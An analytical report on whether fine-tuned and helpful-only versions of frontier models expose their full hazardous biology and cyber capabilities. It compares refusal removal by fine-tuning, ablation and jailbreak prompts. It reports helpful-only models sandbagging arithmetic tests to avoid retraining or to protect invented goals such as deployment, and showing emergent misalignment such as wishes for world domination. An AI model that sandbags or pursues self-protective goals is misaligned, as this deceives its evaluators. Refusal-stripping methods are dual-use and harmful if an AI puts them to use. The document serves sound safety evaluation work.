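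The largest losses came in a preliminary test of longer tasks. Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 30 open-ended biology tasks, and let it use tools and delegate to other agents. It normally scored 58.6%. Under nine of the attacks, it lost an average of 40% of that score, with losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6% depending on the attack. The same model had lost 8–15% on the question-and-answer benchmarks. The researchers caution that they adapted the attacks to this setting in only one of many possible ways, and that a more skilled attacker might preserve more of the capability.

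These figures may not carry over to fine-tuning, because a prompt attack adds text that the model must process while it works on the problem. Zhu and colleagues found that attacks that added more text tended to reduce accuracy more (a rank correlation of 0.69). A fine-tuned model that no longer refuses can be asked the question plainly. Any capability it loses is due to changes in its weights, which depend on the training data and the amount of training.

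The helpful-only version had no refusals to bypass in the agentic tasks, so the attacks themselves caused the whole 40% loss. The same model performed at its normal level when asked plainly. An API-tuned model could in principle do so too, and 40% would then greatly overstate its capability loss.

The decline in capability loss from Haiku to Opus won't necessarily carry over to fine-tuning either. It occurs partly because better models understand complicated prompts better, which has no obvious bearing on how well they withstand changes to their weights. Larger open models did lose less quality in Dombrowski and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, but that is a separate finding about a different kind of damage. The difference between recall and reasoning could be smaller after fine-tuning, because the model has no extra text to handle, or larger, if the training has discouraged it from reasoning.

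### Do the scores support "equally capable"?

Removing refusals seems to leave recall mostly intact. Most of the API-tuned models stayed within a few percent of their original scores on general knowledge, and removing refusals from open models left their answers to WMDP questions almost unchanged. An API-tuned model would therefore probably help an attacker who mainly lacks information about as much as the original would if it complied.

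There is much less evidence for the claim on long and difficult tasks. *Jailbreak-Tuning* acknowledges that MMLU doesn't directly measure harmful capability, that its test of harmful answers checks whether they are specific and convincing but not whether they are correct, and that its experiments didn't cover agents. Its headline claim is therefore broader than its measurements. The models it tested are also old and lack the separate reasoning stage that the models now causing the most concern depend on.

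Small losses in capability could matter a great deal in agentic work, where one mistake can ruin the rest of the task. Consider a 20-step task in which the model must get every step right and can't correct errors. A model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will finish the task 0.99^20 = 82% of the time. If fine-tuning lowers the success rate per step to 97%, the model will finish 0.97^20 = 54% of the time. A relative drop of 2% per step, which a 570-question test might not detect, therefore reduces the completion rate by about a third. Real agents can often notice and repair their mistakes, which would reduce the effect unless fine-tuning has also made them worse at that.

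None of this shows that API-tuned models are much worse at long tasks. Fine-tuning can remove refusals without measurably reducing capability, as OpenAI found when it did so with reinforcement learning. But the published scores for API-tuned models would look much the same whether or not the models had lost some of their ability to do long tasks.

A tester can narrow the uncertainty without the developer's help. The released model will usually attempt harmless tasks that resemble the hazardous ones, such as defensive security exercises or planning ordinary laboratory work. The tester can run these tasks before and after tuning, measure how much the model's score fell, and use that to correct the hazardous score. In the earlier invented example, the API-tuned model scored 50% and the danger threshold was 55%. If the model answered all the hazardous questions but lost 10% of its score on comparable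 harmless tasks, a fair estimate of its hazardous score without that loss would be 50 / 0.9, or about 56%, which is over the threshold. The correction assumes that tuning reduced performance on hazardous and harmless tasks by the same proportion, which a tester can't check directly without a version of the model that never refused.

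## Do API-tuned models match developers' helpful-only versions?

Nobody appears to have published a direct comparison of an API-tuned model and the developer's own helpful-only version of that model on the same tests of dangerous capabilities. The nearest evidence comes from open models, whose refusals researchers can remove in more than one way.

### What a fair comparison needs

The API-tuned and helpful-only versions should come from the same model snapshot, since developers update models without renaming them. The tests should include hazardous tasks that the released model refuses, because only those can show how much suppressed ability the tuning has restored.

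Both versions also need the same tools, time limits and thinking budget (the maximum reasoning a model may do before it answers). The tester should record how much reasoning each version actually does, since fine-tuning can make a model skip its reasoning even when the budget allows it. Prompts are harder to equalise because an API-tuned model may do best with the system message from its training data, which has no special value for the helpful-only version. One solution is to test both versions with a shared prompt, then again with the prompt that suits each best.

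The tester also has to count refusals separately from wrong answers. SecureBio (2026) tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external biological filters switched off, and reported "refusal-corrected" scores that leave out refused questions. On a test about work with especially dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5.5 scored 64.7% and refused almost no questions. Claude Opus 4 scored higher after the correction, but it had refused over 90% of the test, so the two scores cover very different sets of questions. A fairer comparison would use only the questions both models answered and report each model's refusal rate.

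Some refusals also contain partial answers. In several protein-design tasks, GPT-5.5 said it couldn't help, then completed part of the task. SecureBio's raw scores include this partial work, but its corrected scores exclude every such run. Someone comparing two versions of a model would have to choose one rule in advance and apply it to both.

David and Gervais (2026) used much of this design on open models in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*. They compared each of four models with a version that someone else had altered to refuse less. The original and altered models attempted each of 30 small security tasks five times in a sealed environment, with the same tools and limits. Automatic checks decided whether each run succeeded, and each failed run got a single label so that refusals were counted separately from failures to use the tools.

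The altered version of Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, succeeded in 14.0% of its 150 runs, while the original succeeded in one run (0.7%). Neither version refused anything, so refusals don't explain the gap. The altered Gemma was also better at ordinary coding tasks, so the gap wasn't specific to security. The original Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did better than its altered version (5.3% against 2.0%), and the altered Llama 3.1 8B couldn't reliably follow the format for using tools. David and Gervais caution that whoever made the altered versions may have changed more than the refusals. For the same reason, a comparison of an API-tuned model with a helpful-only version would need harmless control tasks. If the API-tuned model also did worse on those, general damage would be a more likely explanation than leftover refusals.

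### How many questions it would take

Suppose that both versions get about half the questions right, and a tester wants to detect a gap of 5 percentage points. If the two results are statistically independent, the number of questions that each version must answer is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the share of correct answers and d is the gap. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With p = 0.5 and d = 0.05, this comes to 7.84 × 0.5 / 0.0025 = 1,568, or about 1,570 questions each.

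Few hazardous-capability tests are that long. Pairing the questions helps, which means giving both versions the same ones and comparing the results question by question. Questions that both get right, or both get wrong, then contribute nothing to the gap, and the number needed depends on the share of questions, D, on which only one version is right:

n ≈ 7.84 × D / d²

Two unrelated models that each score 50% would differ on half the questions by chance, so the tester would again need 1,568 questions. Two versions of one model should differ much less often. If they differ on 20% of the questions, the tester needs about 630. The table applies both formulas to four real tests, assuming scores near 50%.

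| Test | Questions | Smallest gap detectable without pairing | With pairing, if the versions differ on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 1,520 | 5 points | 3 points |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 322 | 11 points | 7 points |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 108 | 19 points | 12 points |
| World Class Biology | 96 | 20 points | 13 points |

The only test long enough to detect a 5-point gap is the multiple-choice one, whose questions released models can already answer. On World Class Biology, which covers knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, an API-tuned model could score 10 points lower than the helpful-only version and the tester would probably miss it. Finding "no significant difference" would therefore be weak evidence that the two match. To show a match, the tester should decide beforehand how large a gap is tolerable, then show that the measured gap, plus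 or minus its margin of error, stays within that limit.

Asking the same questions repeatedly averages out only the randomness in the model's answers. SecureBio ran the virology test at least ten times and reported GPT-5.5's score as 52.0%, give or take 0.3 points. But a different set of 322 questions might have been easier or harder, and that uncertainty has a standard error of about 2.8 points. The tester would also need to repeat the tuning job, because Fraser and colleagues found that models tuned in the same way can behave quite differently.

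### Who could run the comparison

A developer that sells fine-tuning could most easily compare an API-tuned model with a helpful-only version of the same model. OpenAI had both a public tuning service and its own helpful-only version for o4-mini. Google could make the same comparison with Gemini 3.8 Flash if it has or trains a helpful-only version.

Outsiders who get a helpful-only version of a model may not be able to fine-tune the same model through the API. SecureBio received the launch candidate of GPT-5.6 Sol and a railfree (helpful-only) version of the same checkpoint, but it couldn't make an API-tuned version for comparison because OpenAI's public tuning service didn't offer the model.

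Governments might be able to compare API-tuned models with developers' helpful-only versions. Bowen and colleagues recommend that the law require developers to give safety agencies access to versions without safeguards, under strict security. They point to Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets the authorities evaluate general-purpose models through APIs or other technical means, including access to source code. An agency with access to a version without safeguards could fine-tune the public model itself and compare the two. It would have to fine-tune OpenAI's models before the company's tuning service closes in January.

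### Scores from before and after safety training

Developers have published some scores for versions of their models with and without safety training. OpenAI (2025) calls these versions "post-mitigation" and "pre-mitigation", respectively, in its system card for GPT-4.5, a large model without a separate reasoning stage.

| Test | Pre-mitigation | Post-mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats, five stages | 0–59%, depending on the stage | 0% at every stage |
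| ProtocolQA, open-ended (fixing faulty laboratory protocols) | 18% | 18% |
| WMDP biology | 83% | 85% |
| Multiple-choice questions from OpenAI's job interviews | 80% | 80% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 35% | 38% |
| Agentic tasks (getting hold of resources such as computing power) | 25% | 40% |

Refusals caused the zeros in the first row, so of the six tests, only that one could show whether API tuning recovers what safety training suppressed. If an API-tuned GPT-4.5 had scored 53% on the stage where the pre-mitigation version scored 59%, the recovered share would have been 53/59, or 0.90. The other five tests, like the MMLU results for API-tuned models, can show whether tuning has damaged a model but not how much hidden ability it has uncovered.

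In the agentic tasks, the released version scored 15 points higher than the pre-mitigation version, which had no safety training. OpenAI doesn't explain this. It tested early checkpoints as well as the launched model, so the pre-mitigation version may have been an earlier checkpoint or had less training of other kinds. An API-tuned model starts from the released version, so it could inherit this advantage and outscore the pre-mitigation version on similar tasks. The recovered share could then exceed 1.

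Before-and-after scores for GPT-4o would be more useful, because outsiders have removed that model's refusals through the API and published the results. But OpenAI's card discusses no such scores. It mentions GPT-4o only as a comparison, for example to report that GPT-4.5 scored 15 points higher on 350 virology questions.

### Harmless chemistry as a stand-in

FAR.AI had no access to versions without safety training when it compared four commercial models, so it used the released models' scores on WMDP-Chem, a set of chemistry questions that models almost never refuse. According to *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, FAR.AI's summary of the work by Bowen and colleagues, o1 and GPT-4o answered 70–75% correctly, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 55% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 45%. Only o1 and GPT-4o would count as dangerous without their safeguards if the danger threshold were 60%, and none of the four would if it were 80%.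 FAR.AI describes its thresholds as arbitrary and the exercise as a demonstration, not a safety assessment.

The method assumes that a version without refusals would know about as much chemistry as the released one. GPT-4.5's two WMDP biology scores, 83% and 85%, suggest that this assumption is reasonable for multiple-choice questions. However, the method gives the same estimate for every refusal-free version of a model, whether the developer or an outsider made it, so it can't detect a difference between them.

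Bowen and colleagues also fine-tuned five open Llama 3 models to comply, and their results show that multiple-choice scores reveal little about performance on open-ended questions. Multiple-choice accuracy changed by no more than 2 points in any model. On the 39 hazardous open-ended questions, refusals fell sharply, from 84% to 3% in the 3-billion-parameter (3B) model, but that model's correct answers also fell, from 18% to 8%. In Llama 3.3 70B, correct answers rose from 15% to 23%. With 39 questions, these changes in correct answers represent only three or four answers. The automatic marking was also unreliable, since the 3B model can't have refused 84% of the questions and answered 18% correctly. Bowen and colleagues trust the multiple-choice scores more.

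### Both sides of the comparison on open models

The Safety Gap Toolkit, software released in 2025, comes closest to a matched comparison. It runs the same tests on a model and on two versions of it with refusals removed. One version comes from SFT on a small set of harmful requests with compliant answers. The other comes from refusal ablation, the training-free method from the previous section, which edits the weights to suppress the internal signal associated with refusing. Dombrowski and colleagues, who released the toolkit, applied it to Meta's Llama 3 models and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, although they had to train the largest one separately.

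The researchers estimated what they call effective dangerous capability by multiplying a model's accuracy on WMDP's multiple-choice questions by the share of hazardous open-ended requests it fulfils. The safety gap is the difference in this product before and after refusals are removed. They had a model write the 1,111 requests, of which 283 concern biological weapons, 312 chemical weapons and 516 cyberattacks. They used these proxies because they knew of no test with realistic dangerous requests and expert answers, and publishing one could itself be a security risk.

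The toolkit's two methods, SFT and ablation, can stand in for API tuning and the developer's helpful-only version, although the toolkit wasn't built to study API tuning. SFT resembles what an API customer does, and Dombrowski and colleagues trained small low-rank corrections, as Microsoft's tuning service does. Ablation can serve as the helpful-only version because it removed nearly all refusals from the larger models and changed little else that the toolkit measures. The last column of the table gives the recovered share of effective dangerous capability, calculated from the published biology scores with the ablated version as the reference.

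| Llama model | WMDP biology accuracy: original, SFT, ablated | Hazardous biology requests fulfilled: original, SFT, ablated | Quality of harmless answers: original, SFT, ablated | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2 1B | 57%, 57%, 56% | 2%, 58%, 67% | 80%, 58%, 81% | 0.88 |
| 3.2 3B | 66%, 67%, 66% | 3%, 70%, 85% | 89%, 74%, 87% | 0.83 |
| 3.1 8B | 73%, 73%, 74% | 0%, 73%, 98% | 93%, 70%, 92% | 0.73 |
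| 3.3 70B | 82%, 82%, 82% | 18%, 78%, 99% | 97%, 84%, 98% | 0.74 |
| 3.1 405B | 85%, 85%, no result | 3%, 80%, no result | 97%, 92%, no result | – |

For the 8B model, accuracy times the share of requests fulfilled is 0.73 × 0.73 = 0.53 after SFT and 0.74 × 0.98 = 0.73 after ablation. The original model scores 0, so SFT recovers about 0.73 of the ablated model's score (0.53 / 0.73). Almost all of the shortfall comes from requests the fine-tuned model still didn't fulfil, because its accuracy was nearly the same. An outsider with only the fine-tuned model would underestimate the danger mainly because the tuning was incomplete, and could discover this by counting the remaining refusals.

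After SFT, effective dangerous capability rose with each increase in model size, from 0.33 at 1B to 0.68 at 405B. The safety gap also widened overall, though it dipped slightly at 70B because the original Llama 3.3 70B already fulfilled 18% of the requests.

SFT came closer to matching ablation on the Qwen models. The fine-tuned 7B, 32B and 72B versions fulfilled 92–98% of the biology requests, and the ablated versions fulfilled 98–100%. Their recovered shares, calculated the same way, range from 0.92 to 1.01. The original Qwen models were less strict, fulfilling 20–43% of the requests, which may have made their refusals easier to train away. How closely SFT matches ablation seems to depend on the model, and nobody has shown whether a closed model such as GPT-4.1 behaves more like Llama or Qwen.

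The recovered share doesn't count the damage SFT did to written answers. Llama 405B, the largest Llama, lost only 5 points, so the closed models on sale may also lose little if they are comparable to it. Training sometimes lowered multiple-choice scores too. When Dombrowski and colleagues trained Qwen 72B on 1,000 harmless examples instead, its score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell from 63% to 54%.

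Ablation is also an imperfect substitute for a developer's helpful-only version, which may have flaws of its own. It failed on the smallest Qwen model, and the researchers couldn't make a good ablated version of Llama 405B. They acknowledge that the product they use to estimate danger would be too high if models were worse at answering hazardous questions than harmless ones. In a summary of the work, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), they add that their small training sets may not bring out everything a model can do. A developer with more data might therefore get a higher score than either method did. The toolkit also has no tasks that require tools or many steps. Apart from differences caused by refusals, GPT-4.5's two versions differed most on agentic tasks.

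## Do helpful-only versions themselves show everything?

A developer's helpful-only version is the natural point of comparison for an API-tuned model, but it also comes from extra training, which can go wrong. The main study of how it goes wrong is *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, by researchers working through MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, which both support AI safety research. They tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They also tested two altered open models, Jinx-32B (a version of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B) and a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model with its refusals removed by ablation.

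The researchers measured how these models behave, not how well they do hazardous tasks, so any effect on a dangerous-capability score is an inference from their results.

### Refusals that survive

Most of the five models complied with almost every harmful request. Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still refused some requests from StrongREJECT, a standard set of harmful prompts, and from several other tests. Opus 4.5 did too, but less often.

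Anthropic has run into the same problem in its own biological testing. For its *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic had another model check 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for refusals and deliberate errors. The two latest helpful-only snapshots had high refusal rates on one of SecureBio's biosecurity tests, while earlier ones had refused less than 10% of the time on every task in it. Anthropic didn't consider this a major problem, because the earlier snapshots did about as well as the latest ones on other biological tests and its decision didn't depend on this test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the helpful-only version occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic again judged that this didn't significantly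 affect its conclusions.

To keep refusals from hiding what Opus 4.5 could do, Anthropic ran its automated biological tests on several snapshots, with and without safety training, and reported the highest score on each test. A refusal by one snapshot doesn't lower the reported score as long as another one answers. This method slightly overstates ability, because the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. If four snapshots are equally able and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest will overstate their ability by about 2 points on average. That is a minor error compared with mistaking a refusal for an inability. Trials with human participants take too long to repeat on several snapshots, so Anthropic ran those on a single helpful-only version from an earlier snapshot.

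If the helpful-only version still refuses some questions, API tuning also seems to recover more capability than it does. In the earlier invented example, the helpful-only version scored 60% and the API-tuned model scored 50%, which gave a recovered share of 0.75. If the helpful-only version had refused a sixth of the questions and done equally well on the rest, it would have scored 50% too. The recovered share would then be 1, as if the tuning had recovered everything.

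Starting from a model that has had no safety training doesn't guarantee full compliance either. The researchers took several open base models, which have learned to predict text but not yet to act as assistants, and used only harmless maths transcripts to teach them to follow instructions. The models then followed instructions on other subjects too, but some often refused harmful requests. These models had presumably learned to refuse from text written by or about other AI assistants.

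A refusal count can also miss answers that leave out the requested information. Qwen models avoid topics that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive, either by refusing or by giving the party's line. One of the researchers published rates for both, measured when the models reasoned before answering.

| Model | Refused | Gave the party's line | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, original | 21.0% | 72.5% | 6.5% |
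| Qwen3.5, ablated | 0% | 96.5% | 3.5% |
| Jinx-32B | 5.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |

Ablation removed every refusal, but the model gave the party's line instead. Without reasoning, the share of uncensored answers rose only from 0.5% to 8.5% after ablation. *Jinx* (Zhao and Dong, 2025) reports that its model's refusals fell from 89% to zero on 100 harmful requests. The model still refused some of these political questions, so a zero refusal rate on one test does not guarantee zero on another.

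Training a model to censor political topics differs from training it to be safe on biology, and nobody has shown that a helpful-only version gives evasive answers on hazardous science in the same way. But when OpenAI tested the released GPT-6 Astra on biology, it found deliberately incomplete answers as well as refusals. A tester who removes the refusals from such a model should also check whether it still gives evasive answers.

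### Sandbagging on arithmetic

To test for sandbagging, the researchers repeated an experiment that Meinke and colleagues published in 2024. The model gets simple arithmetic problems and reads a document suggesting that a high score will have consequences for it, such as retraining. In one setting, the system prompt also gives the model a goal that those consequences would obstruct. Because the problems are easy, a low score suggests the model is underperforming on purpose.

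When given a conflicting goal, helpful-only Opus 4.5 sandbagged much more often than ordinary Opus 4.5. The other helpful-only models sandbagged about as much as their ordinary counterparts, or less. In its written reasoning, ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only version explicitly put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy.

This looks more like excessive obedience than an attempt to hide ability from testers. In a normal hazardous-capability test, the evaluator asks for the model's best work and gives it no reason to hold back, so the result doesn't show that Opus 4.5's published scores were too low. The risk of underperformance is greater in agentic tests, where the model reads files and pursues goals the evaluator wrote, because a badly worded goal could give it a reason to hold back.

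Anthropic's checks found little sandbagging in real evaluations. Apart from the refusals on SecureBio's test, the grading model had wrongly flagged every suspicious Opus 4.5 transcript that a researcher reviewed. Anthropic also looked for tests on which a later snapshot did much worse than an earlier one, and found only cases of increased refusal and two AI-research tests that rewarded cheating. Comparing snapshots can catch an ability that disappears during training, but not one that the model has never shown.

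For Mythos 5.1, the grading model read 500 transcripts from the helpful-only version and rated none above 1 out of 10 for sandbagging. If at least 0.6% of all transcripts contained visible sandbagging, a random sample of 500 would have less than a 5% chance of including none of them. One transcript ended in gibberish after a malformed tool call, which is a failure of competence but would also lower a score.

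Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported less clear-cut results. The grading model flagged 18 of 850 transcripts, 500 of which came from a helpful-only snapshot. In 16, the tested model found a way to score higher on a cybersecurity or AI-research test but declined to use it because it would have been cheating. The other two came from biosecurity tasks. In one, the model considered mentioning some limitations of its answer and possible fixes but left them out because it decided they were outside the task. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results.

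These audits depend on the model revealing its intentions in writing. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its check would probably miss subtle sandbagging that a model never put into words. However, it thought current models were unlikely to sandbag this way consistently without sometimes revealing it.

### The side effects of training for compliance

Anthropic hasn't published how it trains its helpful-only models, so the researchers couldn't trace the flaws to particular steps. They built their own helpful-only versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open Qwen models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Their simple recipe was SFT and then RL on examples of compliance with harmful requests, with maths problems added to preserve general ability.

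The resulting models had many of the same flaws as the existing ones. They showed some emergent misalignment (broad bad behaviour that develops after training on narrow data), which generally grew as training went on. It was mostly subtle in Haiku, which often expressed a wish for greater capabilities but only occasionally gave a highly inappropriate answer unprompted. The models also tended to endorse users' delusions, and they kept helping with harmful requests even when the system prompt told them to refuse. When asked about a harmful answer they had just given, they very often expressed regret, as did Jinx and helpful-only Sonnet 4.5. This suggests that the training changed what the models did without changing much of what they professed to value.

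The existing models varied widely in how misaligned they were. Jinx was by far the worst, sometimes recommending crimes in response to innocent questions and expressing a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 gave misaligned answers much less often, and these usually expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help users better.

As a control, the researchers repeated the SFT with the same amount of harmless data in place of the compliance examples. The models still refused harmful requests and didn't become seriously misaligned, so the content of the training data mattered. The control didn't include RL, so it doesn't measure how much of the damage came from that stage. The result also differs from that of Fraser and colleagues, who found that harmless data alone substantially raised compliance in two small open models.

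Training on harmless data may change a model more once it is already helpful-only. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o had a misalignment score of 7% before further tuning. Training it on some harmless human-written datasets raised the score to as much as three times that level. The researchers didn't investigate whether other models react the same way.

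The compliance training used only English examples, but the models also complied at high rates with harmful requests in Chinese. The Qwen models also became less censored, although nothing in their training data dealt with censorship.

None of these tests shows whether removing refusals weakened the models' reasoning, but Zhao and Dong's scores for the Jinx series give some idea. Jinx-32B fell from 66.9% to 62.6% on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, and from 87.1% to 80.1% on a set of competition-style maths problems, relative drops of 6% and 8%. The relative drop in maths was under 1% for the 14B version and 16% for the 8B one. The maths test has only 64 problems, so Jinx-32B's drop amounts to four or five problems, but the GPQA scores fell at all three sizes. Zhao and Dong call the degradation minor, but it is large enough to matter near a danger threshold. A developer with more resources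 might well avoid it.

### Training on a written character

The researchers then tried to fix the flaws by training the models to have a character as well as to comply. They wrote a constitution, a document describing how a helpful-only model should behave and why, and added conversations about it to SFT and RL. During RL, another model judged whether the answers followed the constitution, without seeing the reasoning behind them. In a second version, the researchers also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution between SFT and RL.

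Both versions improved on the simple recipe. The models were less misaligned, seldom disowned their harmful answers, and were better at obeying a system prompt that told them to refuse. They also complied with harmful requests at a high rate, and the Qwen models were less censored. To check whether the misalignment had only become harder to trigger, the researchers asked the models about power-seeking straight after a series of harmful requests. The models trained on documents then became slightly more misaligned but remained much better than the other helpful-only models. All the new models still often endorsed users' delusions, although their training had included material meant to prevent this.

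The models trained on the synthetic documents sandbagged significantly more on the arithmetic test than both the ordinary models and the other helpful-only ones, whether or not they had an assigned goal. When they had no assigned goal, they sometimes invented one, such as getting deployed or avoiding the removal of their knowledge, and underperformed to protect it. This is more worrying for a capability test than the behaviour of helpful-only Opus 4.5, because a tester can't prevent it by keeping conflicting goals out of the system prompt. Documents describing a model with a settled identity may also give the model something to protect, but the researchers didn't test this.

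These motives were explicit in the models' reasoning, so a developer who reads it could catch them, but a customer of a fine-tuning API may see only the answers.

### Which flaws could change a hazardous score?

The study's findings matter to a capability test only if they change the performance the test measures. The table lists the likely effects for each kind of test. These are inferences, because the researchers didn't run such tests on these models.

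| Flaw | Exam-style questions | Long tasks and trials with people |
|---|---|---|
| Leftover refusals | Lower the score, but a tester can count them | One refusal can end the task |
| Evasive answers | Lower the score without appearing in the refusal count | The same |
| Sandbagging | Lowers the score | Lowers the score, and the test materials may provoke it |
| Weaker reasoning | Lowers the score on hard questions | Probably a larger loss, because errors accumulate |
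| Endorsing users' false beliefs | Little effect | People's mistakes go uncorrected |
| Regret after complying | None | Could interrupt work that takes several exchanges |
| Ignoring instructions to refuse | None | None |
| Less sympathy for distressed users | None | None |

The effect of misalignment on test scores is less clear. A preference for fewer restrictions is a matter of values and needn't affect scores. But a model that gives harmful advice to ordinary users might also give bad advice to a tester, and one with the goal of being deployed has a reason to look safe. Nobody has measured whether either tendency lowers scores on hazardous tasks.

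Most flaws that could change a helpful-only model's score would lower it, so a high score is stronger evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks one.

A model's tendency to agree with users could matter a good deal in trials with people. Most of the experts who tested Mythos 5.1 on weapons scenarios used a helpful-only snapshot. They found that it produced optimistic plans, dismissed real obstacles until someone challenged it, and sometimes gave figures that proved to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the ordinary model but thought they might be more pronounced in the helpful-only one. If so, the trials understate how much the same model would help a novice if it complied without being so agreeable. However, a group of Anthropic's science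 fellows found that the model did push back on weak ideas.

The experts' ratings vary too much to settle the question. On a scale from 0 to 4, two of the chemists rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic can't repeat the hazardous trials with the ordinary model, because the model would refuse. But Anthropic could give the ordinary and helpful-only versions to people planning harmless laboratory work and compare how many mistakes each version fails to catch.

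## How much can further training add once refusals are gone?

A helpful-only version with none of these flaws would still have had no practice at hazardous tasks. The clearest published measurement of what such practice adds is OpenAI's study of gpt-oss-120b, a reasoning model whose weights it released in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) made a version of the model that no longer refused. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible at biology and at breaking into computers, and compared the results.

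Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Refusal rates are of little use for judging a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can retrain it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, strong RL software, the ability to collect data on harmful tasks and a computing budget of perhaps seven figures in US dollars. The attacker could not build a comparable model from scratch. For comparison, gpt-oss-120b originally took 2.1 million hours to train on Nvidia's H100 chips, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million.

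### Removing the refusals

In the first stage, the researchers used RL to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. After mild tuning of the settings, the model refused almost none of these requests and kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA. OpenAI has used the same process to make helpful-only versions of other models, including ChatGPT agent.

This stage was meant to make the model comply. The second stage built skill at particular hazardous tasks, with separate branches for biology and security.

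### Training for biology

For biology, the researchers used RL to train the model on a mixture of public, internal and expert-written material, with access to a web browser. They included the compliance training from the first stage so that the model wouldn't start refusing again. In early experiments, the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. METR (2025), which reviewed the method before the release, recommended training data closer to that task, and OpenAI added protocols with deliberately inserted errors.

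OpenAI then tested the models on four sets of questions. Gryphon Free Response requires long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. Tacit Knowledge is a multiple-choice test of the unwritten know-how needed for those stages. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench test whether a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure, and TroubleshootingBench uses procedures that aren't available online. The scores below come from PaperNotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a summary of the study. "Maximised" means the version with all the biology training.

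| Test | Released | Refusal-free | Refusal-free, with browsing | Maximised | Helpful-only o3, with browsing | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | 0.0% | 62.5% | 66.9% | 71.5% | 72.0% | 20% |
| Tacit Knowledge | 68.0% | 67.0% | 75.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% | 80% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 26.5% | 22.5% | 25.6% | 28.2% | 39.2% | 54% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 23.0% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 25.7% | 32.2% | 36.4% |

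The released model scored zero on Gryphon because it refused to answer. Removing the refusals raised its score to 62.5%, three times the approximate expert baseline, before any biology training. Adding that training and the browser raised the score by 9 points, to 71.5%. If the maximised model is the reference, removing refusals alone gives a recovered share of 62.5 / 71.5, or 0.87.

The released model rarely refused questions on the other three tests, so the first stage had little hidden ability to recover. The largest change at that stage was a 4-point drop on ProtocolQA, or about four of its 108 questions. The maximised model scored higher than the refusal-free version by 9 points on Tacit Knowledge, 6 on ProtocolQA and 2 on TroubleshootingBench, where the gain was one question out of 52.

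Most of the gain on Tacit Knowledge came with browsing. The extra biology data added another 0.3 to 4.6 points on the four tests. The ProtocolQA result is the most surprising, because the researchers had aimed part of the training at the skill this test measures, yet the maximised model scored only 1.7 points higher than the released one and about half as high as the experts. The researchers also used more computing power on each question by having many copies of the model answer independently and taking the most common answer, but this did not improve scores on Tacit Knowledge.

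The comparison with o3, a stronger closed model from OpenAI, was important for the release decision. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Wallace and colleagues used a helpful-only o3 to represent the most an attacker could get from the closed model by working around its refusals. This version led the maximised gpt-oss by 11 points on ProtocolQA and 6.5 on TroubleshootingBench, and the two were level on Gryphon.

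On Tacit Knowledge, gpt-oss and o3 scored about a point apart. Wallace and colleagues put gpt-oss ahead, while PaperNotes and OpenAI's model card put o3 ahead. The model card used the final release and Wallace and colleagues used a slightly earlier checkpoint, but a one-point gap means little anyway.

The o3 in this comparison had a browser and no refusals but had not received the extra biology training, so its scores are not an upper limit on what it can do. Even so, a weaker model trained for the task did not outscore it. The choice of underlying model mattered more here than the extra training.

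### Why SecureBio's tests gave a different ranking

OpenAI also ran four tests with SecureBio. On average, the maximised gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 (a Chinese open-weight model) with browsing. The table gives the scores for three of the tests.

| Test | Refusal-free gpt-oss | Refusal-free, with browsing | Maximised gpt-oss | Helpful-only o3, with browsing |
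|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 48.7% | 54.2% | 53.6% | 49.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 47.9% | 48.5% | 48.8% | 47.5% |
| World-Class Biology | 42.0% | 49.6% | 47.9% | 54.8% |

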